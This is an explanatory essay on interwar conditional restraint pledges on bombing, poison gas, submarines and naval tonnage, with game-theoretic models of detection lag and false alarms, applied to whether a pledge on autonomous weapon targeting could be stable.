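# Conditional restraint pledges on weapons: the interwar record and its lessons for autonomous targeting

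## Pledges of restraint that hold only if the other side restrains itself

In September 1939, as the Second World War began, Britain, France and Germany each promised not to bomb civilians as long as their opponents did not. A year later, Germany was bombing London and Britain was bombing Berlin.

A conditional restraint pledge is a promise not to build or use a weapon as long as named others also hold back. Between the two world wars, states made such pledges about battleships, submarines, bombers and poison gas. A government that would never give up a weapon alone can still sign one, because it gives up nothing that its enemy keeps. But the pledge lasts only while each side believes the other is keeping it, and in wartime that belief often rests on poor evidence. Any government that offered such a pledge on weapons that pick their own targets would face the same trade-off.

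### The parts of a pledge

A conditional pledge has three parts. The limit is what the party promises not to do. The trigger is the event that frees the party from its promise, usually a deliberate or accidental breach of the pledge. The release is what the party may do after the trigger occurs, from taking one matching step to disregarding the limit entirely.

The short pledge that France sent to Washington on the first day of the war contains all three. William Bullitt (1939), the American ambassador in Paris, cabled the text home. The limit was an order to French commanders not to bomb civilian populations and to keep to "strictly military objectives". The trigger was the enemy's failure to observe the restrictions that France had placed on its own air forces. The release allowed France to take "any action which it might consider appropriate". Britain and France used nearly the same words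 in a joint declaration that month, reproduced in a newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's archive of old newspapers.

Nothing in the French text ties the response to the size of the offence, so on paper one bombed street would have freed France from its pledge and allowed it to bomb every city in Germany. France also named no umpire, so it alone would have judged whether the enemy had crossed a line that France itself had drawn.

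The promises of 1939 also left it unclear whose breach would count, and where. The American president, Franklin Roosevelt (1939), had asked for them in an appeal that tied each government's restraint to the conduct of "all of their opponents". Read literally, this meant that one country's bombing could end its allies' protection. In the House of Lords, the Labour peer Lord Strabolgi asked whether Germany's promises covered every front, including Poland, on which it had not formally declared war, or only the war with Britain. Hansard's *War and Civilians German Declarations* (1939), part of the official record of Parliament, gives the reply of the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, who had only the text to go on and could find no geographical limit in it. Strabolgi regarded an illegal attack on any ally as an attack on Britain. On that view, German bombing of a Polish town would have freed the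 Royal Air Force to bomb Germany, though on a narrower view it would not.

### Bans, threats and moratoria

An unconditional ban applies whatever the enemy does. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, for example, undertake never to use chemical weapons under any circumstances, even in reply to a gas attack. A pledge can use absolute language and still be conditional. Roosevelt asked governments to promise that they would "in no event, and under no circumstances" bomb civilians, but the same sentence made the promise conditional on their opponents' restraint. Hitler's answer, which Hansard also prints, "unconditionally" endorsed the request for public declarations, but called the other side's good conduct a "self-evident prerequisite" for keeping the German order in force.

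A conditional pledge usually carries a threat of retaliation, but unlike a bare threat it also includes a promise of restraint that the other side can hold the state to. Throughout the Cold War, the United States threatened to answer a Soviet nuclear attack in kind but declined to promise that it would not use nuclear weapons first, so using them first would not have broken a pledge.

In a unilateral moratorium, a state restrains itself without asking for anything in return and may end the restraint when it likes. The United States declared such a moratorium in 2022, when it announced that it would no longer conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. A moratorium and a conditional pledge can be hard to tell apart. The British Embassy (1939) in Washington told the Americans that avoiding civilian targets was already settled British policy, which sounds like a decision London had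 taken for its own reasons, but the same sentence made the policy conditional on all of Britain's opponents observing the same rules.

Lawyers have several standard ways to write the condition into a treaty:

- A general participation clause makes a rule binding only if every state in the war is a party to it, so one small belligerent outside the treaty can switch the rule off for everybody.
- A first-use reservation is a statement, made on joining a ban, that the ban lapses toward any enemy who breaks it.
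- An escalator clause is a treaty article that lets a party exceed a limit, after notice, when another power's building threatens it.

Germany's wartime promise on gas came in a diplomatic note but worked like a first-use reservation. The German government undertook to observe the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons, but kept "full liberty of action" if the enemy infringed it. An escalator clause in a naval treaty is milder, because it only permits a party to build more ships. A party can invoke it even if no one has broken the treaty, since the country whose shipbuilding causes alarm may never have signed.

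### Limits on building and limits on use

The naval treaties limited what states could build in peacetime by capping the tonnage of warships and the size of their guns. A battleship occupies a dockyard for years before it is complete, so a rival has time to notice it, protest, and start building one of its own. Even a state that cheats successfully gains an advantage slowly.

The wartime pledges on bombing and gas limited the use of weapons but let states keep them. Britain, France and Germany gave up none of their bombers in 1939, and a state could join the Geneva Protocol and go on filling gas shells. Such a limit is much easier to accept because nobody has to scrap anything, but a government can also abandon it with a single order. If it concludes, rightly or wrongly, that the enemy has broken the pledge, its aircraft can be over the enemy's cities the same night.

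The submarine rules were limits on use. They governed how submarines could treat merchant ships but did not ban navies from having submarines.

### How a weapon selects a target

Soldiers call the sequence that ends in a strike the kill chain. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), an explainer in the online security law journal Just Security, divides it into three stages: identify, track, and engage. The sequence can be divided further. Suppose the camera on a drone flying over a road detects a moving shape. Software, or a person watching the video, identifies the shape as a tank and not a tractor, and the drone tracks it. Someone or something then selects that tank to attack. The next step is deciding when to fire, and a guidance system then steers the munition through its last seconds of flight.

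Machines can do most of this without much controversy. The argument is about target selection. The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. It sorts weapons into three categories by the human operator's role in that step.

A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. It may find and track candidates, show them to the operator, rank the chosen targets, time the shot and home in. The Switchblade 600, from the American firm AeroVironment, is a semi-autonomous loitering munition, a drone that waits in the air for a target and then dives into it. According to Just Security, operators largely piloted earlier versions by hand until the final dive, and the guidance system could keep chasing a selected target if the radio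 link failed. Fire-and-forget homing missiles also count as semi-autonomous if crews use them in a way that makes it likely the seeker will find only the intended target.

The operator may select a group as well as a single object, which makes the limits of the category less clear. The Department of Defense accepts "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as a specific target group but rules out a general class, such as every tank of a given model. Just Security describes a case that this wording does not settle. A commander sends a swarm of drones against a formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may pursue them one by one, or whether the human choice stopped applying when the formation broke up.

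An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Altius drones of Anduril, an American defence company, are designed to work this way. They can carry out the whole mission cycle alone, and Anduril has marketed them as having an "operator on the loop". But its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final decision to engage or abort, which would make the Altius a semi-autonomous weapon in practice.

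An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator. The US Department of Defense includes operator-supervised weapons in this category; nobody can call off the others. The Israeli Harpy arguably qualified as an autonomous weapon in the early 1990s because it could detect, attack and destroy enemy radar transmitters on its own, though a radar's signal makes it far easier to recognise than a tank under trees.

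Evidence on whether newer weapons are fully autonomous is mixed. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a drone that Russia deployed in February 2025, as an autonomous loitering munition, and Just Security relays reports that it can run the whole kill chain without an operator. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls the V2U "fully autonomous" but also says that no one has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy. The safest reading is that Russia has come closest to full autonomy, and that outsiders do not know how well the V2U chooses targets.

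Autonomous targeting means the selection and engagement of targets by an autonomous weapon system. The term excludes software that only recommends targets to a person. CSIS expects this distinction to break down, because programs that merge sensor feeds and assign drones to targets will soon be able to make the targeting decision themselves. It wants the American definition to cover any agent that can select and engage targets, whether the agent is built into a munition or is software that commands many munitions.

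The American categories determine how much scrutiny a weapon gets. Semi-autonomous weapons need no special senior review, and neither do supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles by engaging materiel, such as incoming missiles. Most others need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that, contrary to a number of news reports, American policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons. The directive's wording may change, since a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days.

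The Altius is harder to address in a pledge than the Harpy because the same drone can fall into different categories depending on how its owner configures it and what orders the crew has. A limit on building autonomous weapons might cover it, but a limit on using them would not as long as an operator approved each strike, and the enemy would have to trust that this was happening.

A 2021 United Nations report described the Libyan government's use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against supply convoys and retreating fighters. Because the drones seem to have struck without a data link to an operator, some analysts concluded that they had acted autonomously. STM, the manufacturer, disputes this. If a conditional pledge on autonomous targeting had been in force, one side could have accused the other of breaking it, and the other could have denied it, both in good faith.

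### The question and the four interwar cases

The question is whether a pledge to use weapons that choose their own targets only if the other side uses them first could be stable, and what definitions, verification and clause wording would help. A pledge is stable here if it can survive an accident or a false report without releasing everyone from it.

The best evidence comes from four attempts that the major powers made within a single generation:

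- Naval tonnage and gun limits, 1922 to 1938. These limited building, contained escalator clauses, and broke down before the war.
- Submarine rules, 1930 to 1941. A submarine had to see a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. The rules gave way soon after fighting began.
- Pledges against bombing cities, 1938 to 1940. These held for some months.
- The ban on first use of poison gas, 1925 to 1945. It held between the main European enemies, though Japan used gas in China.

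The last three are useful to compare because they had so much in common. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994) examines all three between Britain and Germany. When the war began, governments recognised a limit on each kind of warfare and wanted it to hold, even though they thought all three militarily significant. Accidents or unintended acts played some part in every case, including gas. Some of these incidents led to escalation, and governments disregarded others.

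## When a conditional pledge enforces itself

No court or police force could have made Britain and Germany keep their promises about bombing, submarines and gas. James Morrow (2009), a political scientist at the University of Michigan, writes in a draft chapter for New York University's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium* that states at war have "no recourse to a higher sanction". He argues that a law of war limits violence only where both sides understand the limit and each finds it worthwhile to stay within it. A conditional restraint pledge has to work the same way, with each side keeping it because the other would otherwise abandon it.

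Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when the threat of retaliation is strong enough to enforce a conditional pledge. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured what a government gains by bombing first.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Two states must each decide whether to hold back from a weapon or use it, without knowing what the other will choose. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3 (R, the reward for mutual restraint). If both use the weapon, each gets 1 (P, the punishment for mutual use). If only one uses it, that state gets 5 (T, the temptation to cheat) and the other gets 0 (S, the sucker's payoff). A game with payoffs in the order T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma.

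Each state does better by using the weapon, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other uses the weapon. Both therefore use it and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Promising restraint beforehand does not help, because a state loses nothing by breaking the promise.

Breaking a conditional pledge can leave a state worse off if the same two states face the choice again every month. How much worse off depends on the discount factor, d, the value of a payoff next month as a fraction of the same payoff now. With d = 0.9, next month's payoff counts for 90% of this month's, and the payoff after that for 81%. In wartime, d must also account for the chance that the war ends, or the government falls, before next month. Political scientists call the weight of these later rounds the shadow of the future, and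 *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) suggests ways to lengthen it.

### How long a breach can go unnoticed

Suppose each state holds back until it discovers a breach, then uses the weapon in every round for the rest of the war. Suppose also that a cheat gets k rounds of one-sided use before the other side discovers the breach, where k is the detection lag.

A state that keeps the pledge collects R in every round, which adds up to R/(1 − d), or 30 when d is 0.9. A state that cheats collects T for k rounds and P in every round after that. Keeping the pledge pays at least as well as cheating when

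R ≥ T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k

which rearranges to

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The right-hand side is the cheat's gain in each round before discovery, T − R, divided by the drop in its payoff once the other side finds out, T − P. For these payoffs the fraction is 2/4, or 0.5. With d at 0.9, d to the sixth power is 0.53 and d to the seventh is 0.48, so the pledge holds with a detection lag of six rounds and fails at seven. Six rounds of undiscovered cheating followed by punishment are worth 28.7 in total, and seven are worth 30.9, against 30 for restraint. The longest lag at which the pledge holds is sensitive to d, falling to three rounds at 0.8 and rising to 68 at 0.99.

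Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives the same condition in continuous time. The lag in this model includes the time a state needs to respond as well as the time it needs to notice cheating. If both were zero, a cheat would gain nothing even in the short run, and there would be no enforcement problem.

Fearon also points out that governments have no reason to bargain seriously over a deal they expect to be unenforceable. The agreements historians can study are therefore mostly ones whose signatories thought the monitoring problem was manageable. That applies to the four interwar cases too, so their record may not be typical of every weapon that someone might have wanted to limit.

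### False alarms

The condition above assumes that a state discovers only real breaches. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, list four sources of uncertainty between rivals: deliberate misrepresentation, imperfect intelligence, problems of interpretation and problems of control. Any of the last three can make an honest state appear to be cheating. An observer may miscount aircraft, an analyst may mistake a raid on a railway yard for one on the surrounding town, or a crew may bomb the wrong place against orders.

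Suppose neither government cheats or wants to, but in any month each has a 2% chance of wrongly seeing a breach and ending the pledge. The chance that neither side makes this mistake in a given month is 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96%. The pledge then has a 62% chance of surviving one year and a 38% chance of surviving two, and it lasts about 25 months on average.

False alarms also make deliberate cheating more attractive, because keeping a pledge is worth less if it will probably collapse anyway. If a round is a month, the next round is now worth 0.9 × 0.96, or about 0.86, of the present one. The longest detection lag at which the pledge still enforces itself drops from six rounds to four.

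### Milder replies

Much of this fragility comes from the way a breach releases a state from its pledge. Ending the pledge for good after one apparent breach gives an opponent the strongest reason not to cheat, but it also makes any mistake about a breach permanent. The French pledge of 1939 allowed this kind of response.

The best-known milder reply is tit-for-tat, which means holding back at first and then doing whatever the other side did in the previous round. It did best in the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, in which programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another without errors.

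Tit-for-tat does worse when a side can mistake restraint for a breach. Suppose Britain and Germany both follow it, and in March Britain wrongly sees a German breach. Britain retaliates in April while Germany is still holding back. In May Germany retaliates for that attack, while Britain copies Germany's April restraint and holds back. The two go on attacking in alternate months, and each averages 2.5 a round instead of 3. If a second false alarm occurs during this feud, both attack at once, and after that neither has any restraint to copy. At a 2% monthly error rate, the slide into continuous use by both sides takes about 75 months on average, three times as long as the pledge lasts if the first alarm ends it.

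Axelrod and Jianzhong Wu examined ways to restore cooperation after errors in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995). One is generosity, or sometimes letting an apparent breach pass. Another is contrition, in which a state whose own mistake provoked a reply accepts the reply without answering it. They found generous tit-for-tat highly effective against players who had not adapted to errors, and contrite tit-for-tat even better at restoring cooperation among players who had.

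Contrition works only if the state that made the mistake knows it. A government whose bomber crew hit the wrong town can discover the error and accept one retaliatory raid without striking back. In the March example, only Britain made a mistake, and it does not know that it did.

Generosity helps in both situations, but too much of it makes cheating worthwhile. Suppose a state overlooks a fraction g of apparent breaches, chosen at random, and answers the rest with one month of retaliation. A cheat gains 2 in the month it cheats. The next month it returns to restraint and, if the other side retaliates, gets 0 instead of 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, its expected loss is 2.7 × (1 − g), which is at least as large as the gain only if g is no more than about 0.26. So a state in this position can overlook roughly one apparent breach in four. If both sides do that, a feud that starts by mistake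 ends after about four attacks on average.

People who know that mistakes happen tend to tolerate a first defection. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 volunteers at Harvard play the repeated prisoner's dilemma for money. After each round the game had a seven in eight chance of continuing, and in the main versions a computer reversed each player's chosen move one time in eight. Where the payoffs could support cooperation, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones, and players went on cooperating in 63 to 77% of the rounds right after a partner's first defection, compared with 13 to 42% in similar games without errors. The most common cooperative strategies waited for two or three defections before punishing.

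The mistakes in that experiment correspond to wartime accidents, but not to misreadings of what the other side did. Players always saw the move their partner had made and were unsure only whether the partner had meant it. They also knew the exact error rate, and they took home $22 on average. A cabinet deciding whether a town was bombed because of a navigation error has less information and much more at stake. A substantial number of the players also defected every time.

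A state can also scale its reply to the offence. A proportionate reply limits the harm from a false alarm, because a raid on one airfield leaves the rest of the pledge in force. To deter cheating, though, the reply must inflict a loss at least as large as the cheat's gain, and larger if some breaches go undetected. If half go undetected, the loss from each reply must be twice the gain. Like-for-like retaliation is then too weak to deter, although it may be the most that the victim's lawyers or allies will accept.

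### How much proof to demand

A government worried about false alarms can wait for better evidence before it acts. Suppose each side ends the pledge only after seeing an apparent breach in two consecutive months. With the same 2% error rate, the pledge now has about a 99% chance of surviving its first year, up from 62%. But waiting also adds a month to the time it takes to discover real cheating. That matters little if discovery used to take three months, but if it used to take six, the lag rises to seven and cheating pays.

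The improvement also depends on the two errors being independent, and often they will not be. If Britain mistakes German minelaying flights for bombing raids because the two look alike on its plots, it is likely to make the same mistake the next month. A second such report then adds delay but little proof. A report from a different source, such as a neutral consul in the town, adds much more proof.

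Better monitoring can reduce false alarms without adding to the lag, but it does not always produce clearer evidence. O'Neill's *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* examines American officials' demand for arms control verification that would give unambiguous evidence about Soviet compliance. In O'Neill's model, a verification system can give more ambiguous evidence and still be better at both deterring violations and avoiding false alarms. When a reliable system reports something suspicious, the inspector has good reason to believe it. But a rival who knows how reliable the system is has less reason to cheat, so an innocent explanation also becomes more likely, and the inspector is left unsure.

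### When both sides would rather hold back

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state would most like to use the weapon alone. Some governments, however, see no profit in bombing cities and fear only being bombed without replying. Their payoffs are R = 4 for mutual restraint, T = 3 for using the weapon alone, P = 2 for mutual use and S = 0 for being the only one to hold back. These payoffs define the assurance game. Neither side has a reason to cheat on an opponent it trusts to hold back, but each would rather use the weapon than be the only one not using it.

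Let p be the probability that the other side holds back. Holding back is worth 4p on average, and using the weapon is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Holding back is better only if p is above two thirds. Two governments that both prefer mutual restraint will both use the weapon if each thinks the other is only 60% likely to hold back.

A small doubt about whether an opponent prefers restraint can be enough to cause an arms race. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström study two players who almost certainly both prefer that neither acquire new weapons, with a small probability that either one would arm regardless. They find conditions under which the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern of choices from which neither player would want to depart, is an arms race with probability one. A player who only slightly prefers restraint arms because the opponent might be the kind that always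 arms. That makes arming more likely overall, which pushes players with a stronger preference for restraint to arm as well.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma turns into an assurance game too once both sides threaten to retaliate. A state that holds back until it discovers a breach does best if its opponent follows the same policy and badly if its opponent is already cheating. So even when the lag is short enough for the pledge to hold, each side must still have some trust in the other at the start. The amount rises steeply with the lag (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and d = 0.9 throughout):

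| Detection lag in rounds | Total from cheating an opponent who holds back | Total from mutual restraint | Lowest probability of the other side's restraint at which holding back pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0 | 30 | 6% |
| 3 | 20.8 | 30 | 23% |
| 5 | 26.4 | 30 | 53% |
| 6 | 28.7 | 30 | 79% |
| 7 | 30.9 | 30 | none is high enough |

A pledge with a six-round lag passes the earlier test, but only a government that already has considerable confidence in its enemy would keep it. Almost any government would risk keeping a pledge with a one-round lag.

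A state can need less trust in the other side if it declares restraint openly and first. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, analyse a version of the assurance game in which one state moves and the other watches before replying. The first state knows that an attack will bring an attack in return, so attacking is worth only 2, while holding back is worth 4 if the other side is well disposed. Holding back is therefore the better choice if the probability that the other side is well disposed is above one half, instead of the two thirds required without the first move. If the second state misreads restraint as attack 2% of the time, the required probability rises to 51%. The advantage of going first disappears when misreadings reach 25%.

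The same model shows that a state that rarely mistakes restraint for an attack is more likely to retaliate when it does. Suppose the second state thinks there is a 10% chance that the first would attack in any case, and then sees what looks like an attack. If it misreads restraint only 2% of the time, it should now put the chance that the attack is real at 85%, far above the one third at which retaliating becomes the better choice. If it misreads restraint 25% of the time, it should put that chance at 31%, and it does better to let the incident go.

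Over many rounds, the outcome depends mostly on whether each side knows that the other has misread it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that if both can see the error, two well-disposed states always reach lasting peace eventually. The state whose act looked hostile understands its opponent's hostility and keeps showing restraint until the opponent recognizes it. If only the state that made the error sees the false signal, a single early error can trap both in permanent conflict, because each takes the other's retaliation as proof of bad intent. When states remember only the latest exchange, conflict is cyclical. Rarer errors then start fewer conflicts but make each one last longer, and the share of time in conflict does not shrink to zero unless mistrust shrinks too.

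These results rest on strong simplifications. Each state cares only about the current round, so it cannot hold back now for the sake of a better future, and no state ever fails to notice a real attack. The finding about shared knowledge still has a practical use. A government that asks its enemy, through a neutral embassy, what happened over a particular town gives the enemy a chance to learn that it has been misunderstood. Asking takes little effort, but it does take time, which lengthens the lag.

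### What breaks the logic

The threat of retaliation cannot deter a first blow that would destroy the victim's means of replying, however quickly the attack is detected. Even when the victim can reply, a pledge may fail if striking first is valuable enough. If the temptation payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, which represents the gain from striking first, rises from 5 to 20, the pledge survives only if discovery takes a single round. At 22 it fails even then. The assurance game is almost as fragile. Raising the payoff for attacking alone from 3 to 3.8 leaves mutual restraint as the outcome both sides prefer, but it raises the trust each side needs in the other's restraint from 67% to 91%.

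A government fighting for survival gives less weight to the enemy's future restraint because it may not last long enough to benefit from it, so its d is lower. If it gives itself an even chance of lasting another month and otherwise discounts at 0.9, its effective d is 0.45. That is below the 0.5 needed for the pledge to enforce itself, even if the enemy would discover a breach after one round.

Being close to victory can threaten a pledge just as much as being close to defeat. In *Modeling Minutia*, the technical companion to the draft chapter, Morrow (2009) models war as a series of battles along a line, with total victory for one side at each end. Violating a treaty raises both a side's chance of winning the next battle and the costs of fighting. Each battle matters more as a side nears its goal, so a violation becomes more tempting. This is a pessimistic case because the sides in the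 model have no future beyond the war to protect. Still, it suggests that in the last months of a war, both the winning and the losing side would be tempted to break a pledge.

A pledge with more parties has more chances to fail by error. If three states each watch the other two, and each watcher has a 2% monthly chance of a false alarm about each state it watches, a pledge that any alarm ends for everybody has a 23% chance of surviving a year. With four states the chance is 5%. Roosevelt's condition of 1939, that all opponents hold back, had this problem. A state with more opponents also needs more trust in each. In the assurance game, a state that faces two independent opponents, and suffers if either one attacks, needs to be 82% sure of each to be two thirds sure of both. A state with several enemies may also not know whose aircraft dropped the bombs. A pledge between pairs of states, in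 which a breach by one enemy releases a party only toward that enemy, avoids multiplying the risks in this way but depends on correctly identifying who committed the breach.

### Objections to the games

Fearon doubts that two-by-two games describe international cooperation well, partly because nobody knows how to assign the payoffs. Analysts end up arguing about whether a government really preferred mutual restraint to one-sided use, and their answer determines the result. That is a fair objection to claiming that a particular pledge could withstand a lag of exactly six months. But for any payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma order, a shorter lag, a longer horizon, a smaller gain from cheating and a more painful breakdown all make the pledge easier to keep. In the assurance game, a bigger advantage from striking first always raises the trust required. A government can act on these effects without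 knowing its enemy's payoffs, for instance by paying for faster detection.

A state is also made up of several players. Legro explains the wartime record largely by the cultures of the armed services, and Morrow's models separate the government from its soldiers. A government that wants its troops to obey a treaty must spend resources catching offenders, and it loses the use of every soldier it arrests. In the model, it either watches closely enough to deter all violations or, where that would take too many resources, does not watch at all. Soldiers on the battlefield decide whether to hold back based on what they expect from the enemy soldiers they meet, and no threat of later retaliation affects their choice. A pledge can therefore fail because soldiers break it, even while both governments still want it.

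Poor discipline does not change the calculation about deliberate, government-ordered breaches. It does raise the expected number of accidents, because any undisciplined crew can cause incidents that the other side may take for policy. A government that cannot control its own forces therefore needs its enemy's forgiveness more, and is in a worse position to ask for it.

Fearon's other complaint is that these games start after the parties have agreed on terms. Governments first have to choose among many possible pledges, and they disagree about which is best. A long shadow of the future makes any one pledge easier to enforce, but it also makes the choice of pledge matter for longer, so each side has more reason to hold out for the version that suits it. A lopsided compromise is also harder to enforce. Suppose mutual restraint under the agreed terms is worth 3 to one state and only 2 to the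 other, perhaps because the other relies more on the weapon. With d at 0.9, the first will keep the pledge as long as discovery takes no more than six rounds, while the second will keep it only if discovery takes no more than two.

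## The escalator clause in the naval treaties, 1922 to 1938

The naval treaties rested on an unequal compromise. In 1922 Japan accepted three tons of battleship for every five that Britain and the United States each kept, and by 1934 its government wanted to end the arrangement. The treaties are also the best record of escalator clauses in use. Diplomats wrote several between 1930 and 1936, and governments invoked two.

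### What the Washington Treaty limited

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Treaty in February 1922 to stop a race in capital ships (battleships and the faster battlecruisers). The treaty, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), capped the total tonnage of capital ships each party could reach as it replaced old ships, at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun of more than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions nobody could start building one for ten years. Smaller warships could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns above 8 inches, but the treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines a navy could have.

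To limit tonnage, the parties had to agree on how to weigh a ship. A ship's displacement is the weight of the water it pushes aside, which equals its own weight, and it changes by thousands of tons as the ship burns fuel. The parties therefore used "standard displacement", the weight of the ship complete, manned and ready for sea, with its ammunition, stores and drinking water but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. Leaving out fuel suited Britain and the United States, whose fleets had oceans to cross, because the fuel they carried for long voyages did not count toward the limit. It also meant that no ship put to sea at its treaty weight, so a foreign observer could not judge a ship's compliance by watching it at sea.

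Each party had to tell the others when it laid a replacement ship's keel, which marked the start of construction, and report the ship's standard displacement, length, beam and draught. No party had a right of inspection.

The 1922 Washington Treaty let parties seek to amend, suspend or end their obligations. Under Article XXI, a party whose security had suffered from "any change of circumstances" could call a conference, but the conference could amend the treaty only by mutual agreement, so a party could not release itself this way. Article XXII let a party at war suspend almost all its obligations after giving notice. The others would then consult, and each could suspend its own obligations if they failed to agree. Article XXIII kept the treaty in force until the end of 1936, and after that until two years after any party gave notice, which would end it for all five.

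None of these was an escalator clause. A government worried about an outsider's shipbuilding had to persuade four other governments or leave.

### Article 21 of the London Treaty

The London Treaty of 1930 extended the caps on total tonnage to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Britain and the United States could each keep 150,000 tons of destroyers, and Japan 105,500. But France and Italy could not settle their rivalry and stayed out of Part III, which contained these caps. Britain was promising to limit its destroyers while France and Italy remained free to build submarines. *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936), a New Zealand Herald editorial, describes the escalator clause as an afterthought that the three remaining parties added for this reason.

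NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, a full text on a website about naval weapons, gives the clause as Article 21. It worked like this:

1. A party concludes that new construction by a power outside Part III has "materially affected" its national security. The party judges this for itself, since the test is "the opinion of that Party".
2. It notifies the other two of the increase it needs, category by category, and gives its reasons.
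3. It may then make the increase.
4. The other two may each make a proportionate increase in the category or categories that the first party specified.
5. They consult promptly through diplomatic channels.

Only naval construction by a country outside Part III could trigger Article 21. If Britain had discovered that Japan was building more cruisers than its quota allowed, it could not have invoked the article, because Japan was one of the three countries bound by Part III.

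The escalator clause released a party from its limits only for certain kinds of ship, and the other parties' increases in response had to be proportionate. But the clause set no upper limit on the increase and no waiting period, and the talks came after the increase, too late to prevent it.

### Japan gives up the ratio

On 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington Treaty, two days before the deadline for ending it on 31 December 1936, the earliest possible date. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that Japan wanted the "discontinuance of the ratio system" and the abolition or strict limitation of what it called aggressive warships. He did not cite warship building by countries outside the treaty as a reason.

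In June 1935 Britain made a separate agreement allowing Germany, which the Treaty of Versailles had confined to a very small fleet, to build up to 35% of British naval strength. Its escape clause let Germany ask Britain to reopen the question if abnormal building by other powers upset the general balance. According to Hansard, a critic in the House of Commons called the deal "rearmament with a vengeance" and said it would let Germany build at least five battleships, 16 cruisers and 30 submarines. A year later Britain cited new European submarines, presumably including some it had agreed to in 1935, as its reason for exceeding its destroyer quota.

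At the naval conference that opened in London in December 1935, Japan proposed a "common upper limit", a single ceiling for every navy, which would have let it build up to equality with Britain and the United States. Japan walked out in January 1936 when the other powers would not accept this as a basis for negotiation. According to testimony to the US Senate's foreign relations committee, reproduced by the online library ibiblio, every naval power at the conference except Britain and the United States refused to sign a new treaty continuing the existing treaty ratios.

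### Britain's old destroyers

Britain invoked Article 21 in the treaty's last months to avoid scrapping old ships. Its navy had received most of its destroyers between 1917 and 1919, so they were wearing out at the same time. In February 1936 the American delegate Norman Davis reported, in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State* (1936), that the British meant to use the clause to keep 40,000 tons of destroyers above their 150,000-ton quota. According to Hansard, an Admiralty minister told the Commons that this meant keeping another 37 destroyers, all more than 12 years old.

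The quotas applied to each fleet as it stood on 31 December 1936, the day Part III expired. The three governments were therefore arguing over whether Britain had to scrap old ships just before it would have been free to keep them.

In May Britain tried to settle the matter by friendly negotiation instead. Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, replied in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)* that he would rather Britain used Article 21, and reserved the right to keep extra American destroyers in proportion. Hansard records that Winston Churchill, then a backbencher, asked in the Commons what tribunal would rule on such questions. Sir Thomas Inskip, the defence minister, said that there was none and that the matter rested on the "judgment and good faith" of the governments concerned, and Churchill then asked who advised the government on the limits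 of its good faith.

Britain sent its formal notice on 15 July, citing naval construction by powers not bound by Part III. The New Zealand Herald thought the British case strong and mentioned the emergency in the Mediterranean and the more than 70 submarines that European navies had begun or planned. The United States answered that it too would "very reluctantly" keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers.

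Japan's reply caused a dispute. Japan's destroyer quota was about 70% of Britain's, which entitled it to some 28,000 extra tons. It did not have that many old destroyers, so it proposed to keep 11,059 tons of destroyers and 15,598 tons of submarines, as the Horowhenua Chronicle's *Old Naval Vessels* (1936) reported from the official British news service. But Article 21 allowed the others to match an increase only in the category that the first party had named, and Britain had named destroyers. The American navy secretary, Claude Swanson, told reporters that the plan would violate the treaty, according to the Southland Times' *Japan's Naval Plans* (1936). But *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State* reported that the Foreign Office did not find the old submarines very alarming, though it could not follow Japan's arithmetic.

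In December the Americans suggested that Japan resolve the problem by invoking Article 21 on its own account. Japan agreed, citing "the requirements of national defense" without naming any outside power whose shipbuilding threatened it. *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman*, by two State Department officials, contains the American reply that Japan was the "sole judge" of whether its security required the submarines, provided that it used Article 21, the treaty's only method for raising the limits.

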